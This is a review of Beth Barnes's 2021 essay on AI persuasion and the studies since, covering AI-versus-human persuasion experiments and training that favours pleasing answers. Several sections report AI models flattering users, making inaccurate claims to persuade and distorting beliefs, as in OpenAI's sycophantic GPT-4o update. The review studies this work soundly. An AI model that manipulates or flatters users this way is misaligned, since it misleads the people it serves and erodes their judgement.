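# Beth Barnes's "Risks from AI persuasion" (2021) and the evidence since

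## What Barnes argued in 2021 and how readers responded

*Risks from AI persuasion* is an essay about how persuasive AI systems could damage a society's ability to reason. Beth Barnes published it in December 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss AI safety. Barnes worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and later founded METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. Barnes credits much of the thinking to Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, but warns that Shulman may not agree with all of it. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, also helped.

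Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by sound or unsound means. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Barnes worried that people with ordinary motives, such as selling things, winning elections or spreading a religion, could use persuasive AI so effectively that their societies stop correcting their own mistakes. This could happen without an AI that seeks power for itself, which was the concern of most writing about AI catastrophe at the time.

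Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar case a year earlier in "Persuasion Tools" (2020). The tools it listed included software that tests political messages, news feeds, chatbots, programs that coach a human persuader during a conversation, and drugs. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that collective reasoning would get worse but not collapse. Kokotajlo thought even a modest decline would be important, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and fixing problems with AI, and gave a 5% chance that the subject would prove more important than alignment itself. Barnes took up the same worry, put more weight on AI personas that people would talk to for months, and tried to estimate probabilities.

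### From cheap persuasion to locked-in beliefs

Barnes's argument starts with the financial incentives to build persuasive AI. Barnes put digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions, but had no source for the propaganda figure that seemed reliable. Entertainment companies would pay for attractive, controllable avatars in any case. Barnes also argued that persuasion is easy to train. Developers need some signal of whether the model did well, and they can get one cheaply by letting people talk to the model and then asking what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder because an expert has to check the explanations. Barnes acknowledged that what people report just after a chat may not be what they believe, or act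 on, a week later.

Barnes also thought the evidence for mass persuasion was weak. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda studies Barnes had seen found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, mostly from a few minutes of viewing a week. Barnes attributed these small effects to the limited personal attention persuaders can give, rather than to people's stubbornness. Spouses and friends probably change opinions much more than advertisements do, though good data are scarce. A campaign cannot give every voter that much attention, but software could. On this view, an AI could have a large effect without being superhumanly persuasive if it spent many hours with people. The inference is plausible, but it was a guess in 2021, because studies of short exposures cannot distinguish stubborn people from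 people nobody has spent enough time on.

Barnes then discusses ideologies, especially political and religious ones. They already compete, and the successful ones tend to encourage followers to recruit others and keep their children from leaving. Their spread is limited because children drift away, converts change the doctrine, and facts contradict false claims. Persuasive AI could weaken all of these limits at once, so that beliefs are passed on with fewer changes and their success depends less on whether they are true.

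A calculation with invented numbers shows how the selection works. Suppose a country has two worldviews, one open and one expansionist. Open families let their children explore other views, and 10% of the children in each generation switch to the expansionist side. Expansionist families preach hard, but some of their claims fail when people check them, and 40% of their children switch to the open side. The population settles when equal numbers switch each way, with the expansionists at 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Now suppose the expansionists get an AI tutor with a soothing answer to every doubt, so that only 5% of their children leave, while open families refuse to use one on their own children. The balance point moves to 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. The expansionist share rises from 20% to 27% in one generation and passes half in the seventh, even though the expansionists' claims are no truer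 than before.

The result in this example comes mostly from uneven use of the technology. If both sides cut their losses eightfold, to 1.25% and 5%, the split stays at 80 to 20, but hardly anyone changes sides. Kokotajlo had expected uneven use, reasoning that large ideologies have more money and data, and so predicted fewer, stronger ideologies. A reader of "Persuasion Tools" answered that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would still spoil debate and destroy the sources that all sides trust. Kokotajlo accepted the point.

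The example also spans seven generations, whereas Barnes expected the technology within five to ten years. The selection matters on that timescale only if AI converts adults quickly, or if a government controls the AI that everyone uses. As evidence of interest in such control, Barnes cited an estimate that party workers in China wrote 500 million social media posts, about 0.5% of the total, and the party propaganda department's published plans to use AI for "thought management". But Bolsover and Howard (2019), whom Barnes also cites, found in data from 2016 that the Chinese state was not using automation in its propaganda.

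Fear could speed this up, because parents who believe that a rival's AI might win over their children have a reason to allow only their own side's sources, which makes leaving the group even rarer. At the extreme, Barnes foresaw either ideological groups with almost no contact between them or an authoritarianism that no longer faces any challenge from within. Both would stall moral progress and the cooperation needed to handle technologies that could end civilisation. This lack of cooperation links persuasion to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

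Isolation may matter more than eloquence in keeping people committed to an ideology. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by Bots and AI* (2026), a LessWrong literature review that links to Barnes's essay, describes the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Participants gave an obviously wrong answer about 33% of the time when everyone around them did. A single dissenter cut that to between 5% and 10%, and the dissenter did not have to be right. If this carries over to ideologies, which nobody has shown, a group that keeps out all dissenters would not need a highly persuasive AI to hold its members, and even with such an AI it would be hard to hold people who have one sceptical friend.

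A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raised a deeper objection. The values that win such a contest will probably resemble those that are already popular, the commenter argued, because rival persuaders have always pushed people towards attractive ideas. Schooling, too, makes people better at arguing, and few regard it as a threat to civilisation. Kokotajlo replied that technology may now change faster than ideas can adapt to it, and that attractive values need not be good ones. Both replies seem right, but the selection argument still needs some reason to think that AI will change the contest more than printing, broadcasting and mass education did.

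### How large Barnes thought the danger was

Barnes judged the threat from AI persuasion to be perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failure. She also estimated that about a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, and that nearly all would involve deception of some kind. If alignment failure carried a 20% risk, persuasion as a separate problem would add about 2 percentage points, and persuasion would also play a large part in about 5 of the original 20. Because the two problems overlap, Barnes concluded that most work on one should also help with the other.

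Timing was a further difficulty, because persuasion is a danger in its own right only if it arrives before AI that can make and carry out plans across different domains over months. Barnes's example was a system that could do 90% of a chief executive's job. After that point, manipulation is one of many tools available to a misaligned AI, and the concern is the AI's goals. Barnes thought a gap of several years was possible, since a model can learn to persuade from conversations lasting minutes or hours but gets far less practice at planning over months. Two years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise predicted superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, expected a shorter gap but thought that people were "vastly underestimating" the problem. *AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) reproduces their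 exchange.

Barnes concedes in a note at the top of the essay that it dwells too much on whether persuasion comes first. Barnes suspected that the bigger danger might be a world that has solved alignment only in some narrow sense. AIs in that world do what their users ask, but nobody is philosophically competent enough to keep persuasive AI from distorting how people work out what they value.

Barnes was also wary of alarms about declining public reasoning. In Barnes's view, most past alarms had been wrong and social media probably had not increased polarisation, so anyone raising a new alarm should meet a higher standard of evidence. Barnes also argued that people profess many absurd beliefs to show loyalty to their group and seldom act on them, which makes these beliefs easier to change and less important, though repeating them can lead some people to believe in earnest. The later literature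 mostly supports Barnes's caution. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by Bots and AI* cites a review from the Reuters Institute and Oxford that found no support for the "filter bubble" hypothesis, and a 2025 survey of 129 studies whose results conflicted depending on method.

### What readers said

In a long comment that used the vocabulary of "Persuasion Tools", one reader accepted the argument but thought Barnes's examples were too exotic. The commenter described a scenario without companions or charismatic avatars, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective by 2026. One censor with good software replaces hundreds. If an hour a week of slanted content moved people two percentile points along the political spectrum in 2020, similar content made with the AI of 2025 moves them four. The commenter thought this was dangerous enough,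 since ideologies with the tools would take ground from those without them.

The censorship half of that scenario is stronger than the propaganda half. Cheap censorship works however stubborn people are, because it removes the arguments they would otherwise meet. The propaganda half depends on the starting figure of two points, which the commenter offered only as an illustration, and doubling a very small effect still gives a small one. But the comment does address a weakness in Barnes's original case, which required people to form close ties with machines before much could happen. A government that already controls the media does not have to wait for that.

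Barnes had imagined companies using companion bots to stir up sympathy against regulation. As an experiment, Kokotajlo asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for its view of a bill to stop chatbots from persuading people. In five runs, it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and became confused once. Kokotajlo thought companies would not need to write these appeals for sympathy, because chatbots would learn both positions from public debate and training would make the rewarded answers more common. Five runs are too few to show that, especially since the question mentioned that some people think chatbots deserve empathy. The results are consistent with the model having no settled position for training to overcome.

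Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, wrote the most searching reply. Barnes had urged AI companies to narrow the gap between how easily they can train a model to persuade and how easily they can train one to explain correctly. Wei Dai answered that this gap is widest in philosophy, because anyone can report whether a philosophical argument convinced them, but nobody can say with confidence what would make one correct. Wei Dai asked why an otherwise fairly thorough essay had left this out. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Wei Dai, 2019) had already given the difficulty of philosophy as a reason to worry about AI.

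Other subjects are also hard to check, and an AI could propose a bad economic policy that looks good. But a country can usually abandon a failed policy, whereas people who adopt a mistaken view about what is worth valuing may no longer want to reconsider it. An AI that filters what people read could help a little. Without knowing which side is right, it might notice that a letter is one-sided and warn that a different letter would have made the opposite case just as convincingly. This works only if the filter knows the missing counterarguments. Otherwise, the letter may persuade the filter too. Wei Dai's point therefore extends Barnes's note about philosophical competence, and it is harder to answer than anything else in the thread. Wei Dai has continued to pursue the subject. Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy* discusses both AI superpersuasion and whether people must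 understand how philosophy makes progress before they trust AIs with questions about the long-run future.

The dispute over advertising was more bad-tempered. Barnes had written that there are no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. One reader objected that direct-response marketing, such as junk mail and online sales ads, has a long record of tests with measurable effects on revenue. Another replied that rigorous studies find tiny effects, citing Johnson and colleagues (2017), who tracked 2.2 billion Google ads through to purchases and sign-ups. This reader asked three times for the literature on the other side, but was offered only books on the history of marketing.

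The sceptic had the stronger evidence, but the two were partly measuring different things. A marketer's test usually compares one advertisement with another. One can sell far more than the other even if both change almost nobody's behaviour, and a tiny effect is still profitable when sending the message costs next to nothing. Measuring an advertisement's effect requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, which is difficult enough to have its own literature. The *‘ads’ directory* on gwern.net, a running list of such research, includes a 2019 paper by Gordon and colleagues that compares measurement methods using large field experiments at Facebook. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by Bots and AI* calls the effects of political advertising "consistently tiny". These findings do not refute Barnes, whose case rests on long personal contact, but they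 do count against expecting the same effect from large numbers of AI-written advertisements.

### How later writers used the essay

Researchers who measure persuasion have used the essay's vocabulary. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite Barnes among others for the broad sense of "persuasion", which covers both rational argument and manipulation. They prefer it for a practical reason: people and AI systems trying to change someone's mind tend to mix the two, and presenting true facts selectively falls somewhere between them. The broad sense makes experiments easier to run, but a shift in opinion on a questionnaire does not show whether the AI informed or misled someone, and Barnes's argument depends on that difference. The journal version, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), lists addictive companions and misaligned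 autonomous systems as risks alongside fraud and political misinformation.

Other work explored the hope that AI might improve public reasoning. Lukas Finnveden, who researches the long-term consequences of AI, linked to Barnes's essay in two 2024 pieces, "Project ideas: Epistemics" and "What's important in 'AI for epistemics'?". "Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI", a post from January 2022, also links to the essay and treats building honest language models as practice for the larger alignment problem.

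*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by Bots and AI*, the 2026 review on LessWrong, rates the extreme persuasion of individuals as unlikely to be a serious threat for now and advises people who want to reduce AI risk to look for more tractable work elsewhere. It makes an exception for the long-term influence of AI companions and people's dependence on them, which it says need more substantive research.

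## Whether an AI can win people over in one conversation

Barnes defined the strongest level of persuasive AI, highly competent persuasion, by a test that someone could run. The tester warns a person from a modern industrial society that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated avatar, which can produce realistic fake videos and images and may lie or try to manipulate them. The person then talks to the charismatic avatar, which can show them fake sources, for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of such people come away trusting it more than other sources of information, and would keep choosing it over those sources for the next few days unless another system talked them out of it.

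In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to win people over in one conversation at least a year before it could plan over months, given about $100 million of work on top of general progress in machine learning. Barnes called the estimate "very made-up".

### Reasons to expect it and reasons to doubt it

Barnes gave several reasons to think an AI could win people over in one conversation. Training would be cheap, since $100 million would buy 30 million practice chats. Barnes also guessed that persuading most people takes fairly standard tactics, such as rhetorical flourish, faked empathy and a show of belonging to the right group. Language models imitate these well. The effect need not be permanent, as long as people trust the AI enough to come back before it wears off. Trust might be unusually easy to manipulate, since some brain disorders leave people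 certain that impostors have replaced their families, and Barnes wondered whether cults exploit something similar. Finally, the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time with a person and plenty of information about them, set a lower limit on how much persuasion is possible, and Barnes expected that limit to be high.

The main reason to doubt that an AI can win people over in one conversation is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does about important things. Deliberate attempts to find such ways have mostly failed. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success, though Barnes doubted that it was well run. People have long been able to fake photographs without doing great harm. Canvassing and propaganda also have small effects.

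If the evolutionary argument is right, training a model to persuade should bring modest gains, and tailoring messages to a person's psychology should help little. Researchers have now tested both predictions.

### What makes a short chat persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive chat, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 percentage points, against 6 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

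The team also tried something close to Barnes's training scheme. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source Llama models. The smaller of the two rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. At Barnes's rate of $20 an hour, 56,283 ten-minute chats would cost less than $200,000, so Barnes was right that this kind of training is cheap. But the method added only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much, and they think a less restricted version would do better.

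Commercial developers' post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after its initial training, made a bigger difference. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were the same size. The researchers estimate that ten times more computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points. Overall, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%.

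Personalization did far less. Giving the model a participant's views, or training it on such data along with demographic details, added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Prompts based on moral reframing or deep canvassing (patient, non-judgemental listening) did worse than the bare instruction. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, though they found no clear benefit from conversation either.

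These results count against Barnes's guess about flourish and faked empathy. The model persuaded people most when it made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. However, when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to newer systems in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less persuasive and Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive. They also compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20 points and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and the chat took longer, so the extra attention may explain part of the difference.

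Chatbots persuade people less about candidates than about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump shortly before the 2024 presidential election. People who got the Harris chatbot were 3 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, and 2 points less likely to say they would vote for Trump, than people who got the Trump chatbot. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the differences were between 6 and 10 points. Most Americans probably had firmer opinions of their two candidates, which would explain why the American differences were smaller. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposing voters in many cases, but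 those are shifts in preference between the candidates, which can happen without changing a vote.

Facts mattered here too, though not consistently. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, gained him 7 points normally but only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no clear difference to how persuasive the chatbot arguing for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney, was.

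### How AI compares with expert persuaders

Barnes had suggested measuring the lower limit by looking at what the best human persuaders achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with such persuaders directly. The study had 6,923 people to persuade and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best persuaders. The researchers ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and recruited 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone communicated by text, usually for about 14 minutes.

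| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments, which did not include the canvassers, beat the AI's average after the researchers accounted for chance. Coaching helped only slightly. Forty-three debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims, but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

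When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut the AI's claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. In this setting, the AI's advantage was how much it could write. The rules may have exaggerated that advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

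The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results may understate what newer models can do. The contest also covers only part of Barnes's question. Barnes had in mind charismatic people who know their target well and have a lot of time with them, but the debaters and canvassers were typing to strangers.

The AI also raised more money in a separate experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each asked people to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

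When the team went back to participants in September 2026, these effects had mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

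### Changing minds and getting people to act

Politicians and fundraisers usually want people to do something, and a change in people's opinions may be a poor guide to whether they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

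The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinion but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies produced the largest gain in signatures, 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions shifted mainly among people who did not.

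The researchers conclude that we may learn little about behaviour from experiments on attitudes. The warning is fair, but the lack of a correlation is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. They compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so even a moderate link would have been hard to detect. The different results for the factual strategy are more convincing evidence.

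### How far this is from Barnes's definition

None of these experiments tests highly competent persuasion as Barnes defines it. The researchers measured agreement with a policy, a voting intention, a signature or a small gift, while her definition concerns whom people trust on whatever questions come up over the next few days. In the contest with expert humans, 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The 48% isn't comparable to Barnes's threshold, though the numbers are close, because someone can change their mind about a rail subsidy without wanting to get their news from whoever persuaded them.

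Participants also received different warnings. In the contest with expert humans, nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it still shifted their views. That is the closest match to Barnes's test, but knowing that a chatbot supports a candidate is a much milder warning than hearing that it may show you forged videos. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that stronger warnings can reduce the effect.

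Barnes also imagined a talking avatar. If the AI's advantage comes from sending 300 words at once, that advantage may shrink when the AI has to speak at a pace people can follow. The charm of a face and voice might make up for this, but none of these experiments tested that.

The evidence partly supports the evolutionary argument. As the argument suggests, psychological tailoring added little and most effects faded. The argument also concerns important actions, and decisions about a petition or part of a £1 bonus are hardly important. But people were poor at detecting false claims. In the contest with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. People's protection against strangers therefore doesn't seem to come from an ability to spot errors in a fast stream of plausible facts.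 It may be that people don't make major changes to their lives after one conversation, in which case studying a single chat is a poor way to look for the danger Barnes described.

Barnes's 15% estimate therefore remains untested. Researchers could test much of it by giving people the full warning, letting them talk to the avatar for as long as they liked, and checking a few days later which sources they turned to.

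### Whether people will talk to a persuasive machine

These experiments paid every participant to take part. Outside a survey, people can ignore the message, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in all three papers that this may limit the effect more than any lack of persuasive skill. Online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades each of them, so an advertisement seen by millions can persuade more people than a much more persuasive conversation that few people have.

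In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). They included the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI". Some campaigns mainly wanted to hear what voters cared about, while others also tried to change their minds. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, builds its chatbots from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), and voters can text the number again at any time until the campaign ends.

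A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another such company, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By July the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. If 30,000 conversations each raised a candidate's support by about 2 points, the before-to-after change that Lin and colleagues measured for the Harris chatbot, the candidate would gain 600 votes. At 10 points, the gain would be 3,000. Either number could decide a close local race, but neither would matter much in a large state. These estimates hold only if the effect lasts until election day and people who answer campaign texts are as open to persuasion as paid volunteers.

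The calculations support the sceptics for now, though texting costs little to repeat and some people talk to Vector's chatbot for hours, according to Santalucia. Public dislike could also limit AI outreach. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. People found outreach by AI less acceptable than outreach by humans, more threatening to their freedom to decide for themselves, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it. But their willingness to take part did not fall as consistently when the contact was described as AI, so AI outreach may hurt campaigns' reputations more than their response rates. Campaigns in California and North Dakota already have to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message.

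The objection is weaker for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted its assistant to favour one side could reach them without texting them first.

### Whether AI persuasion favours truth

In the most hopeful early result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought evidence could not change such believers' minds. The chatbot could answer the particular points each person raised, which few human sceptics have the knowledge or patience to do. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have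 since applied the approach to theories about events that are still unfolding.

If people give up false beliefs when they hear good evidence, persuasive AI might help the truth more than it helps propaganda. A debunking study can't test this on its own, because the AI argues only for the correct side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also tested an AI that argued for conspiracies, and found that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. The truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effects of promoting a conspiracy. Debunking also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a conspiracy had little effect on the posts.

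The political experiments are more worrying because the models made inaccurate claims without being told to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries the ones supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

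False claims do not seem to persuade people because they are false. When the 2025 team told a large Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model made to keep producing claims runs out of good ones. Listeners rarely notice, so carelessness makes a persuader hardly any less effective.

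That leaves accuracy largely up to whoever builds and runs the model. In the conspiracy experiments, telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at spreading false theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a propagandist would not choose GPT-5.2 or add that instruction. The small Llama model, which became as persuasive as GPT-4o after a little extra training, is free to download, and its users can leave out such safeguards.

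## Influence through companions and assistants used for months

Barnes thought AI was twice as likely to gain influence through months of regular use as through a single conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion* assigns a probability of 15% to highly competent persuasion and 30% to each of two weaker systems, the companion bot and the assistant bot, under the same assumptions about cost and timing.

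A companion bot is an AI persona made for one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. It meets the definition if, after some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with it, want to keep talking to it, and are swayed by its opinions about as much as they would be by those of a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner. The bot's operator must also be able to choose the opinions it promotes.

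An assistant bot gains trust by being useful, sounding wise, and correctly answering everyday questions that users can check. About half of users then expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check. They let it filter much of what they read, for example by writing their news summaries, and become locked in to the product.

Companion and assistant bots would both have long personal contact with their users, which Barnes thought makes a partner more persuasive than an advertisement. People had already bonded with much weaker programs. Some users of Replika, a companion app, believed that it suffered when they left it alone. Once people talk to a persona regularly, its developer can also track their opinions over time, which is a better guide for training than asking them straight after a chat. But Barnes expected adoption to take several years, so this kind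 of influence matters only if more powerful AI does not arrive first.

### How training can favour pleasing answers

Such influence can arise without anyone intending it. A company shows a model's answers to users or paid raters, asks which ones they like, and trains the model to give more like those. Unless an expert also checks the answers, this training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing right one.

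Suppose a user who favours rent control asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt it. One reply gives the best arguments in favour and a weak version of the case against. Another explains who would gain, who would lose and where economists disagree. Say that 70% of such users would give the one-sided reply a thumbs-up and 50% the balanced one, while an economist would score them 0.4 and 0.8 for accuracy. If the reward is the approval rate plus *w* times the accuracy score, the one-sided reply earns 0.7 + 0.4*w* and the balanced reply earns 0.5 + 0.8*w*. The one-sided reply therefore earns more whenever *w* is below 0.5, including when the company never consults an economist and *w* is zero.

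Supporters of rent control would reward replies that favour it and opponents would reward replies against it, so the model learns to work out which side the user is on and argue for it. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike propaganda, it pushes people further towards views they already hold. It might still help a propagandist later, if people come to trust an assistant because it agrees with them.

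OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made GPT-4o flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the rent-control example, this would be a fall in *w*. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

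Experiments confirm that many people like an agreeable chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. People who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

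Commercial chatbots show the same tendency without special instructions. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, in which chatbots tended to go along with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour. Cheng's team also found that developers can reduce the problem. Telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, according to Stanford University (2026). Commercial pressure may be harder to overcome, because a company that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing users to a chatbot that agrees with them.

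*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, is the largest study of real use. It used Claude to examine 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Where beliefs were at risk, the AI was usually endorsing what users already thought, and it rarely made things up.

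Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but above average when users had adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find messages that users regret sending, but not to find falsehoods that users still believe.

### Whether developers followed Barnes's advice

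Barnes advised AI companies not to train their models on naive customer feedback, advice they have followed only in part. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI confirmed that it trains on thumbs ratings and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users like the model. These are improvements on a simple approval score. But people who have adopted a false belief may be satisfied with it for years, so long-term satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

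Anthropic's results suggest that judging replies by broader criteria avoids favouring bad ones but does little to prevent them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then chose among the replies using a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of bad replies by much, whereas users tended to favour such replies.

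### Whether people become attached

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, the warm versions made people feel 10 points more understood than the cold versions did, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

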